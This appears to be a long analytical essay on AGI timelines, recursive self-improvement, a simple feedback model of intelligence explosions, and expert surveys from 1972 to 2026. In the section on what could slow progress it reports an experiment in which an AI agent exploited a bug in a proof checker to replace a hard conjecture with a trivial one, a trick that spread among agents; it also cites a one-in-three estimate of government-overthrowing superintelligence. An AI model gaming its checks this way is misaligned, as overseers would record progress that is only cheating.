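Some of the skeptics' more specific claims soon proved wrong. Live Science reported that some respondents blamed technical bottlenecks for a plateau in benchmark scores and for the delay of OpenAI's rumored GPT-5. OpenAI released GPT-5 five months after the survey came out, and scores did not plateau. The clearest evidence comes from mathematics. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) describes most of the steps in this table.

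| Date | What AI did in mathematics |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Could not reliably add four-digit numbers |
| 2024 | Solved hardly any problems in a high-school competition |
| 2025 | Reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad |
| Early 2026 | Solved open problems posed by Paul Erdős, some of them perhaps open only because nobody had tried |
| September 2026 | Solved a Millennium Prize problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours |
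| November 2026 | Proved the Riemann hypothesis, working with a mathematician |

Scores on the top tier of FrontierMath rose just as fast. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that every earlier system had failed to solve.

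Benchmark scores can mislead because test questions sometimes leak into training data, and Sarma and colleagues cite evidence that this has happened with widely used tests. Solving an open problem is better evidence because there is no answer to leak. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, limits how far the number of primes below any given point can stray from a standard estimate. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof on November 20 that he had found with the company's model Claude. Williams also reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that a group of independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day.

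Claude had human help with the proof. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The result therefore does not show that an unaided machine can do all of a mathematician's work, as HLMI would require. People also can't learn much from the proof yet. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*).

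Even so, these results make it hard to argue that language models cannot truly reason, unless "truly" refers to something that finding proofs does not require. Astra also did well enough on ARC-AGI-3, with its adapter, to show that Chollet's puzzles were less of a barrier than they looked in 2025.

Another belief from the AAAI survey held up somewhat better. About 62% of those who answered thought that human-level reasoning would need to be at least half "symbolic", meaning based on explicit rules and logic of the kind that preceded neural networks. Lean is a symbolic system, and without it nobody would have had good grounds to trust 17 million lines of machine-written proof. But Lean only checks arguments that it is given. The neural network contributed ideas, which skeptics had thought it could not do.

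None of this refutes the 76%. Mathematics is only one kind of work, and it suits reinforcement learning best because answers are easy to check.

### High scores and simple mistakes

The reliability objection has held up better. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), by Kelly and colleagues at Google, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The researchers used questions that at least one model had already gotten wrong, so the exam is harder for models than a random set of easy questions would be. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of the same question, the average fell to 86%.

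Simple arithmetic illustrates that drop. A model with an independent 3% chance of error on each try would be right five times in a row about 86% of the time (0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86). On a job with a hundred steps that all had to be right, it would succeed less than 5% of the time. With an error rate of 0.1% per step, it would succeed about 90% of the time. Real errors are not independent, and a good worker notices and fixes many of them, but a model that is almost always right can still be too unreliable to work unsupervised for a month.

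Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. This fits LeCun's complaint that models learn too much from text and too little from the world. But the best models' single-try scores make it unlikely that everyday common sense is beyond them, since they have the knowledge but apply it unevenly.

### Patel's change of mind

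Patel had argued for a year and a half that models were less useful because they couldn't learn on the job. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. But on November 13 he wrote that AI might match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and would be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030.

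He still thinks today's systems are worse than people at almost everything. GPT-6, in his example, can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. He changed his mind because he now thinks that, to bring about AGI, AI only has to become good enough at AI research to find whatever is missing. If he is right, AGI would hardly be delayed even if today's methods never learn like a human employee, as the critics argue.

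The argument depends on AI research resembling the mathematics that models already do well, and Patel thinks it suits them even better. The philosopher Toby Ord has written that there is very little evidence that AI can "ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematical enquiry", which mathematicians value more than settling another conjecture. AI companies, by contrast, mostly want changes that make training work better, and they can measure whether a change does. Patel cites Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher who thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier by combining ideas that were already known. Patel also paid for a study of public training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026. It found that better data explained more of the improvement than better designs did, and that the data had improved mainly through better filtering and machine-generated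 text. An AI researcher could do that work without expertise in any other field.

His evidence that the process has begun comes from inside the companies. METR staff who spent three months at Anthropic concluded that its progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, and that its use of AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who used coding agents most went from about $1,000 of use a day to over $7,000 during the summer. The OpenAI figure is the weakest evidence because it measures use, not discoveries. METR's finding is the strongest, though it covers only well-scoped tasks.

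The researcher Cindy Wu has identified the most doubtful step, which is finding a score that captures the goal and that a model can't cheat. She thinks turning vague aims into such scores is most of the work of building AGI. Patel answers that good scores exist, such as the loss on text a model has never seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity. These are sensible measures of general ability, but it is much less clear that improving them would produce a machine that gets better at a particular job over six months.

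### The gaps that remain

Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon who sat on the AAAI panel, writes in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) that AI researchers can now name hardly any specific task they feel sure will stay out of AI's reach for long. He recalls that before deep learning, the field kept finding that its methods worked less well than hoped, especially in the complexity of the real world. Recently, some approaches have worked much better than expected.

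That is one researcher's impression of what AI will do soon, not what it does now. Conitzer also tested what a current model can do. He asked it, in a single prompt, to train the largest language model it could from scratch, and it did so without further help. When he asked for improvements, it tried and tested several, apparently with some success. The new model was still not very good, partly because an ordinary user gets so little computing power. Conitzer says the exercise mostly showed that AI can carry out the steps, which is different from having radically new ideas about how to build AI.

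AI still does some things badly, but even a relatively cautious forecaster expects two of those gaps to close within about a year. Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects full automation only around 2040, debated the subject in November. Patel's introduction to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) says that by next year Erdil expects AI to beat any game on the Steam store and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. In its 2025 chapter on robots, the AAAI panel likewise found no intrinsic obstacle to human-level machines that act in the physical world, even though robots were much further behind then.

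Learning on the job matters more to anyone planning for AGI, because LEAP's test covers desk jobs, and many of those depend on months of accumulated experience. Engineers have workarounds, such as larger context windows and better notes, which may be enough. If the next few generations of models can run shops competently for a year with only these improvements, the 76% were probably wrong about scaling. If those models prove more and more remarkable theorems but still can't keep track of last month's orders, the critics were right that something was missing, and the next question is how quickly people or machines can find it.

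## How far beyond human level could machines go, and how fast?

People may not have to find the missing pieces themselves if machines become better than people at designing machines. I. J. Good, a statistician who broke codes with Turing during the Second World War, worked out where that could lead. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued in three steps:

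1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

The first step is only a definition. The second is hard to dispute, although building a machine also takes factories and experiments. Part of the third also follows, because if people managed to build the first ultraintelligent machine, a far better designer with the same resources should be able to improve on it.

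Good's "unquestionably" is too strong, however. Suppose the first machine has an ability of 100 on some scale, its successor gains 50 points, the next gains 25, and every later gain is half the one before. The machines improve forever but never reach 200. An explosion requires each improvement to make the next one come faster, and Good's premises don't guarantee that.

### Advantages over brains

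Machines could surpass people even without an intelligence explosion. Genewein and colleagues list several advantages of digital minds that grow as computers improve. More computing power can make a program think faster, while a brain's speed is more or less fixed. A language model can read several books in seconds, and its working memory can be far larger than a person's. An exact copy of a program includes everything the original has learned, so a company that has trained one good AI engineer can have as many as it can afford to run. Copies of the same model can also directly pool what they learn, whereas people have to explain things to each other.

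The ability to copy AI systems matters most for research. Keeping computer chips improving at their historical pace now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s, and a human researcher takes decades to raise and educate. A company could start 20 times as many AI researchers within hours by moving chips from other work.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that "effective compute", which combines the number of chips, their quality and the efficiency of the software, grows about tenfold a year. After ten more years at that rate, there would be enough to run ten billion copies of an AI for every copy running today, which is more copies than there are people. But the tenfold rate includes spending that grows 2.5-fold a year, or about 9,500-fold in a decade, and the world economy is not big enough to pay for that. Their more cautious calculation counts only better chips and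 software, which would cut the cost of a fixed task to about a quarter each year. A job that costs $1 billion today would then cost about $1,000 in ten years.

Running more copies of an AI may not be enough by itself, because a million copies of one model have the same blind spots, while human organizations benefit from having members who know different things. Nobody yet knows how much many near-identical AIs can achieve beyond what one of them could do with more time.

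### Where the ceiling is

Under one definition, intelligence has a mathematical upper limit. Marcus Hutter, who co-wrote the DeepMind report, devised an imaginary agent called AIXI. It considers every environment that a computer could simulate, gives simpler ones more weight, revises the weights as it makes observations, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No agent does better on average across all those environments. But no computer can run AIXI, and brute-force approximations need enormous increases in computing power for small gains. The theory gives no reason for progress to stop at human level, but it doesn't show how far above that level engineers can get.

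Other limits are more concrete. Signals cannot travel faster than light, and erasing information takes energy. Measurements are never exact, which limits how far ahead anyone can predict the weather or an economy. Experiments on living things can go only as fast as the organisms grow and age, so a superintelligence might have to wait a long time to learn whether a drug extends human life by ten years. Some problems also have no feasible exact solution. No computer will ever play provably perfect chess, because there are far too many possible games. Chess programs still beat every human player, so theoretical limits rarely determine what a superintelligence could do in practice.

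### Four routes

Genewein and colleagues describe four ways to get from human-level AI to superintelligence, and several could happen at once.

The most predictable way to go beyond human level is to keep adding computing power and data and building larger models. It is unclear how much each increase would improve ability. Chess programs became strong partly by searching more moves, but mostly by getting better at selecting which moves to search.

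A second route is a new method, such as a different network design or kind of chip. Nobody can forecast such a discovery from past trends.

Superintelligence could also emerge from a large group of AIs, none of which is a genius. Modern companies already design products that no single employee fully understands. A company staffed by AIs might have fewer layers of management, because an AI chief executive could talk to every employee.

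The last route is Good's, which researchers now call recursive self-improvement. A system can improve itself without rewriting its own code. DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess, Go and shogi and learned from games it played against itself, so its training data improved while its design stayed the same. Language models may already do something similar when they spend a long time on a problem and the next model trains on the result. Genewein and colleagues admit that they have no historical precedent for forecasting how this route would go.

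### A simple feedback model

A small model makes the disagreement about explosions easier to see. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets out of a fixed stock of chips, and let *C* be all the research done so far. Assume that:

*A* = *C*ʳ

growth of *C* per month = *A*

The exponent *r* measures how strongly research improves software efficiency. If *r* is 1, doubling the total amount of research doubles efficiency. If *r* is 0.7, the same doubling raises efficiency by only about 62%. The second line assumes that AI does all the research, so software that is twice as efficient does research twice as fast.

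To double *A*, total research must grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last, but the research goes twice as fast, so the doubling takes 2^(1/*r*)/2 = 2^((1−*r*)/*r*) times as long. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months.

| | *r* = 0.7 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling, relative to the last | 1.35 | 1 | 0.89 |
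| Time for the first ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) | 53 years | 10 years | 6.3 years |
| Time for the next ten | About 1,000 years | 10 years | 2 years |
| Time for the ten after that | About 20,000 years | 10 years | 7.5 months |

When *r* is 1.2, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many fit into a finite period. They add up to 12 / (1 − 0.891), or about 110 months, and efficiency becomes infinite at the end of that period.

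That cannot happen. The twentieth doubling would take about 40 days and the fortieth about four days, which is much less time than it takes to train a large model. Some improvements also run out. If a program uses half of a chip's capacity, perfecting its use of the chip can only double its speed. In practice, growth of this kind slows and levels off in an S-shaped curve, but the plateau could be very high. If *r* stayed at 1.2 for only the first ten doublings, software would still become a thousand times as efficient in a little over six years.

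With an *r* slightly above 1, progress would not look dramatic at first, since ten doublings would take 6.3 years instead of 10. People who expect an explosion within months usually also assume a quick first doubling, because automation would suddenly add a huge number of researchers. If that doubling took two months, every time in the table would be a sixth as long, and the 110 months would become about 18.

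Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, accounts for the delay between an improvement and its use in the next generation of AI. He divides how much an improvement helps later research by how much harder further progress has become. Like the reproduction number of a disease, this ratio has a threshold of 1, and the effect of an improvement grows from one development cycle to the next above it and fades below it. With a ratio of 1.2, the effect can grow by at most 20% per cycle. If each cycle takes six months, the effect needs almost two years to double, however many researchers there are.

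Benchmark scores alone therefore can't show whether an explosion has begun. Heavy spending can produce rapid progress while the ratio is below 1, and a ratio just above 1 may at first produce no visible acceleration. An industry can also cross the threshold before any single company does. Suppose two companies each have a ratio of 0.7 from their own improvements and gain another 0.4 from each other's. Neither could sustain acceleration alone, but together they have a ratio of 1.1.

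### Is the feedback strong enough?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure the feedback with real data. Their test is whether AI progress would keep speeding up if human labor and computing power stayed constant.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Software efficiency rises when training a model to a given level takes less computation. By a simple version of this measure, the time needed to match the 2019 model GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that efficiency triples each year. Research staff and computing power for experiments also roughly tripled each year, so their estimate of *r* is about 1.

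That would be exactly on the boundary in the simple model, which assumes that doubling efficiency also doubles the amount of research. This need not be true, so Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Doubling a model's effective training compute has typically raised its score by about 4.5 points. For research to double as well, each point must make research about 15% more productive. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

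They estimate the actual figure at about 9% a point. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than a model from February 2025, when coding tools had no clear effect on productivity. Staff at Anthropic later reported that AI made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9% a point. At that rate, doubling software efficiency would raise research output by only about half. Without more chips or people, each doubling would then take roughly 1.35 times as long as the last, the same slowdown as in the table's first column, and progress would fade.

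Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold, and even a twofold gain would be worth only about 4% a point.

Other plausible inputs give the opposite answer. The 9% is an average over more than a year in which AI's usefulness rose sharply. If nearly all of a fourfold gain came with the last eight of the 16 points, the recent figure would be about 17%, above the threshold. The estimate of *r* is just as uncertain. A later estimate by Ho, which counts every stage of training, puts efficiency growth at tenfold a year. If research effort only tripled, *r* would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, which the 9% would exceed. But research effort may have more than tripled. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding had grown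 100-fold in six months.

So the calculation doesn't show that an explosion is far off, but it does identify which measurements would help. AI companies have most of that data. Outsiders don't know, for instance, how much the companies spend on running AI systems that do research, or what share of the companies' technical advances AI produces.

### What could slow it down

The most serious dispute is over how much a shortage of chips for experiments would slow progress. AI researchers need chips to test ideas, and Josh You of the research group Epoch AI estimates that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, with final training runs using the rest. If a company had a million AI researchers but no more chips than before, most of them might be waiting for chips. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how well extra researchers can make up for a lack of chips,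 but their results were inconclusive. Better researchers might choose better experiments and need fewer of them, so the outcome partly depends on whether AI acquires good research judgment or only speed.

AI may also speed up some parts of the work and not others. Suppose training a model has two steps that cost the same, and AI makes the first free but cannot improve the second. The total cost falls by half and then stops falling. Cunningham and colleagues think such short spurts of growth are likely, because AI will first improve the parts that are easy to test.

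More chips may be necessary for another reason. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that efficiency has improved faster for the largest models than for small ones, which suggests that many new methods work well only with large amounts of computing power. If chip supplies stopped growing, those methods might be of little use. But researchers may have concentrated on methods for large models because they expected to have more chips, and might have found different methods if the supply had been fixed.

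Later this decade, developers may also run out of high-quality human-written text to train on, and models that train carelessly on their own output get worse. AlphaZero solved this problem by playing against itself, which worked because the rules of a game determine who has won. AI can similarly train on its own exercises in mathematics and programming, where answers can be checked too.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found the same pattern. AI systems improve themselves most reliably when they have a dependable test of success, such as a proof checker. Without outside feedback, models that review their own reasoning sometimes make their answers worse. In nearly all the surveyed work, the system improves against a fixed standard and people still audit the results. Very few systems also revise their own standard of success, as an open-ended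 intelligence explosion would require. The survey covers only published work, so it may miss the most advanced systems inside companies.

Even a dependable test can fail when capable systems look for ways around it. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. The trick spread through the group, although some agents objected and eventually staged a boycott. If an AI company's systems exploited its tests in this way, the company might record rapid improvement when the systems had only got better at cheating.

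AI may also be unable to form fundamentally new concepts. Alexander Lerchner, who also co-wrote the DeepMind report, suspects that systems trained on human writing can recombine human ideas but cannot go beyond them. According to the report, a model trained only on science from before Newton is highly unlikely to be able to work its way to general relativity. Patel proposed almost the same task as a way to measure progress, so someone could test this hypothesis. If Lerchner is right, new ideas would have to come from experiments in the physical world, and the speed of those experiments would limit progress.

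Chip factories, power stations and data centers also take years to build, whereas better software can spread in a day. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026. Governments could also slow AI down, although competition between countries discourages them from doing so. But more capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips, and this second feedback loop could keep progress accelerating even if software improvements alone could not.

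Finally, an explosion might be narrow. AI could become extremely good at programming, mathematics and making training more efficient without getting much better at managing a café. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term. A narrow acceleration would not produce superintelligence in Bostrom's sense unless the AI researchers also discovered how to make machines learn other work efficiently.

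### What researchers expect

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 researchers about these scenarios, conducted in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, raised in 18 interviews, was that it would make every other risk arrive sooner. Only two researchers clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

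The other 23 did not necessarily expect an explosion. Sixteen interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven people named computing power as a possible limit and five named data. Fifteen distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having the ideas to be harder for AI.

Researchers at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through gradual improvements, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Company researchers said they had watched earlier objections fail. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, and one PhD student said that raising the subject could get you "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Both groups have reasons to lean the way they do. Companies have investors to impress, and people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join them.

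The 20 out of 25 figure is a poor estimate of opinion across the field. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who accepted may have been unusually interested in the subject. The team found some participants through papers on self-improvement and others through recommendations. The interviews are more useful for the reasons people gave, but some of those are already out of date. One participant thought AI might need about five more doublings to handle 40-hour tasks. By April 2026, Anthropic had reported that, on some optimization problems, Claude Mythos Preview could beat human researchers given up to 40 hours, though it still did badly at complex debugging.

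ESPAI asked a much larger group of AI researchers to judge the argument that, once AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. In the 2023 survey, just over half gave the argument at least about an even chance of being broadly correct, but fewer than a third considered it likely. The question assumes that AI already does nearly all the research, so the answers are not forecasts of when this acceleration might begin.

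In a small METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. Some well-informed people have since given much higher figures for more extreme events. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, told Patel in *Paul Christiano* (2026) that if companies did not slow down, there was a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government would exist within a year.

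Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project discussed a similar possibility on Patel's podcast on November 27, 2026. In Patel's summary, they disagreed about whether an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil thinks the chance is about 20%, though he said 10% to 20% in the conversation. Kokotajlo thinks it is more than 50%.

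Erdil and Kokotajlo differ mainly over whether software can keep improving itself when the supply of chips and real-world data is roughly fixed. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence that this self-improvement would continue through many factors of ten before fading. Kokotajlo thinks AI will probably take over the whole research process in 2027, and that progress will then most likely accelerate a great deal. He expects today's weaknesses, such as how much data models need to learn something, to disappear fairly quickly after that. He thinks a large number of fast AI researchers would solve the bottlenecks that make Erdil doubtful.

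Neither of them thought the gap between 20% and 50% was very large. They agreed that either figure is high enough that society needs a workable plan.

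## When do experts expect it, and how are they asked?

Unlike Erdil and Kokotajlo, most AI researchers don't think about AI timelines for a living, so finding out what they expect requires surveys. Researchers have run at least a dozen since 1972. The reported dates for a 50% chance of human-level AI range from about 2040 to 2164, and much of that spread comes from how the researchers worded their questions and combined the answers.

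### Surveys up to 2024

Every result in this part is historical, because the respondents had seen only AI systems much weaker than today's. For example, respondents to Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey thought AI would take about 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, but it took three.

Donald Michie, a computer scientist who had worked with Turing and Good during World War II, ran the earliest well-known survey in 1972. He asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI how long it would take to build a computing system with the intelligence of an adult human. Nearly all of them thought it would take at least 20 years, and they split fairly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50. Michie did not ask for probabilities, so nobody can turn his results into a modern timeline.

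Forty years later, Müller and Bostrom did ask for probabilities (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). In 2012 and 2013 they wrote to 549 people from four groups: the participants in each of two conferences, the members of the Greek association for AI, and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. They got 170 replies. Like ESPAI, they asked about "high-level machine intelligence", but they defined it as a machine that could do most human professions as well as a typical person, a much lower standard than ESPAI's. The median respondent gave it a 50% chance by some point between 2040 and 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. The largest group of respondents had attended a conference on AGI, and people who attend one probably expect it sooner than their colleagues do.

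The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) selects researchers by their publications, regardless of their interest in AI's future or views about it. For the first survey, in 2016, its organizers wrote to researchers who had recently published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 answered. Their combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance by 2061 and full automation of labor (FAOL) a 50% chance by 2136.

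In late 2019 a separate team, Zhang, Horowitz and colleagues, surveyed authors from the same two conferences (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). They asked about machines that can do "every or almost every" task people can do now, and 524 of the 2,652 people they contacted took part. The word "almost" makes this milestone easier than HLMI, and the definition does not require machines to be cheaper than people. The 50% date was still 2060, almost the same as ESPAI's.

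For the second ESPAI survey, in the summer of 2022, the organizers invited a random half of the researchers who had published at the two conferences. About 17% of them, or 738 people, replied. The 50% date for HLMI had moved by only one year since 2016, to 2060. The 50% date for FAOL had moved later, to 2164.

The third survey, in October 2023, was much bigger. Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from six leading conferences and journals, found 18,459 working email addresses and got 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. They kept the invitation vague so that it would not mainly attract people with strong views about AI risk. They tested a $50 reward on a small group and, when it raised the response rate, offered it to everyone. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods says that a response rate of around 10% can be expected for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people.

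This time the combined forecast gave FAOL a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. The 50% date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, in little more than a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. The wider range of conferences does not explain the change, because authors from the original two conferences gave answers similar to everyone else's.

The change was much smaller when the questions were specific. Both surveys asked about the same 32 tasks, and the expected dates moved only one year closer on average. Of the 18 tasks also in the 2016 survey, 15 now had later expected dates than in 2016. So respondents seem to have changed their minds about AI in general, but not much about what it would be able to do. In all three surveys, respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI sooner than those who took theirs in North America.

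AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024 and published the results after October 2025 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. Judging by the title, the expected dates have apparently moved closer again, but the announcement does not give the new dates for HLMI or FAOL. Even this survey's answers are now about two years old.

### The 2026 expert panel

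ESPAI's organizers write to thousands of people once, while the Forecasting Research Institute puts new questions to a standing panel, LEAP, every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the experts as computer scientists, economists and technologists. Because the same people answer repeatedly, the institute can see whether individuals change their minds.

The panel's eighth round ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, and was the first to ask about AGI. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, with median years of 2050 for the expert and 2047 for the superforecaster. The experts' quartiles, 2039 and 2065, describe how unsure the typical expert is, so they do not mean that half of the experts chose a date between those years.

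The Forecasting Research Institute asks when most panelists will *agree* that AGI exists. This is reasonable, because there is no accepted test for AGI and votes are easy to count. But each answer then combines a forecast of when AGI will arrive with a forecast of when other panelists will recognize it. Someone who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks the panel will take five years to accept it should answer 2045. If they instead think experts are easily impressed, they should answer with a year before 2040.

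One of the institute's reports mistakenly gave 23% as the experts' probability that AI progress would be "rapid" by 2030. The experts had actually estimated what share of the panel would *say* in 2030 that a rapid scenario best matched reality. An expert who was certain that progress would be slow, but who expected 23% of the panel to call progress rapid anyway, would also have answered 23%. The institute corrected the report after criticism, according to a comment on its forum post *Introducing LEAP*.

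A smaller problem is that the institute's results define AGI in two ways. In the main text, a system has to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in each desk occupation, but in a footnote it has to beat "the top human performance" on most non-physical tasks. A machine could be better than nine out of ten lawyers and still lose to the best one, so the two definitions might be met at different dates.

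Since the AGI question was new, the answers show no trend. But in both this round and one nine months earlier, the panel estimated how much AI will have changed society by 2040. The institute uses a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. In the later round, experts gave a 35% chance to level 9 or 10, well above the roughly 20% chance of AGI by 2039 that their other answers imply. Many of them must think AI could matter as much as agriculture did before most of the panel would call it AGI.

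The panel also forecast METR's time horizon, which is the length of tasks an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037. All three groups expected the time horizon to reach three to four hours by the end of 2026, up from an hour and a half when the round began. On May 8, three days before the round closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

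| Date | Respondents | Milestone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 (history) | Michie: 67 computer scientists | Intelligence of an adult human | Split between 20, 50 and more than 50 years |
| 2012–13 (history) | Müller and Bostrom: 170 people from four groups | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 50% by 2040–2050, 90% by 2075 |
| 2016 (history) | ESPAI: 352 authors | HLMI; FAOL | 50% by 2061; 50% by 2136 |
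| 2019 (history) | Zhang and colleagues: 524 authors | Every or almost every human task | 50% by 2060 |
| 2022 (history) | ESPAI: 738 authors | HLMI; FAOL | 50% by 2060; 50% by 2164 |
| 2023 (history) | ESPAI: 2,778 authors | HLMI; FAOL | 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047; 10% by 2037 and 50% by 2116 |
| 2024 (history) | ESPAI: 1,580 authors | Advanced AI | "Sooner than we thought" |
| April–May 2026 | LEAP: expert panel | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065 |

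LEAP's AGI forecasts are the most recent in the table, but they predate AI solving a Millennium Prize problem in September and helping to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November. Some forecasters have since changed their forecasts a great deal. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predict in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. That is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without any AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group moved its dates earlier mainly because of METR's findings about how much AI has sped up progress at Anthropic.

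This is the opinion of a few people at one organization that specializes in fast scenarios. An AI that can replace AI researchers may still be unable to do many other jobs, so their forecast and LEAP's could both be right. However, Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI experts' forecasts over the previous 18 months had mostly predicted slower progress than occurred.

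### From three answers to one curve

No ESPAI respondent ever said "50% by 2047". That date is the result of a calculation, which starts with three answers from each person.

Half of the respondents give years for fixed probabilities, and the other half give probabilities for fixed periods, which for HLMI are 10, 20 and 40 years. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, published the median answers from 2023:

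| | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for years until HLMI | 10% within 5 years | 50% within 20 years | 90% within 50 years |
| Asked for probabilities of HLMI | 10% within 10 years | 30% within 20 years | 50% within 40 years |

The typical respondent put the 50% date in 2043 when asked for years and in 2063 when asked for probabilities. The organizers assigned the two formats at random, so this is a framing effect, a change in answers caused by a question's wording or format rather than its content. The combined forecasts differ in the same way, with a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years in one format and 34 in the other. Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate, so they give both equal weight.

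This effect is larger than the 13-year change between 2022 and 2023, but it didn't cause that change, because the organizers used both formats in both years. Even the format that produces later dates gave 34 years in 2023, less than the 37 years from both formats combined in 2022.

In 2023, 206 people gave at least one set of probabilities that fell for later dates. The researchers discarded those answers because an event can't be less likely to have happened by a later date than by an earlier one.

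Grace and colleagues then turn each person's three points into a curve that covers every year. They use the gamma distribution, a family of curves that rise smoothly from 0% toward 100%. Two numbers determine the shape of each curve, and a computer picks the pair that brings it closest to the person's answers. A curve with two adjustable numbers can usually match two answers exactly, but not three. Adamczewski found that some curves matched two of a person's answers but were far from the third. One respondent thought the milestone was 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. However, when Adamczewski used more flexible curves that passed through all three points, the combined forecast barely changed.

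Much more depends on how researchers combine the curves. Suppose there are only three respondents, Ada, Ben and Cleo, who give the answers in the first three columns below. One of the simplest gamma curves fits each of them almost perfectly. It gives the chance that HLMI arrives within *t* years as

1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*)

where *m* is the person's own 50% answer. The last two columns come from this formula.

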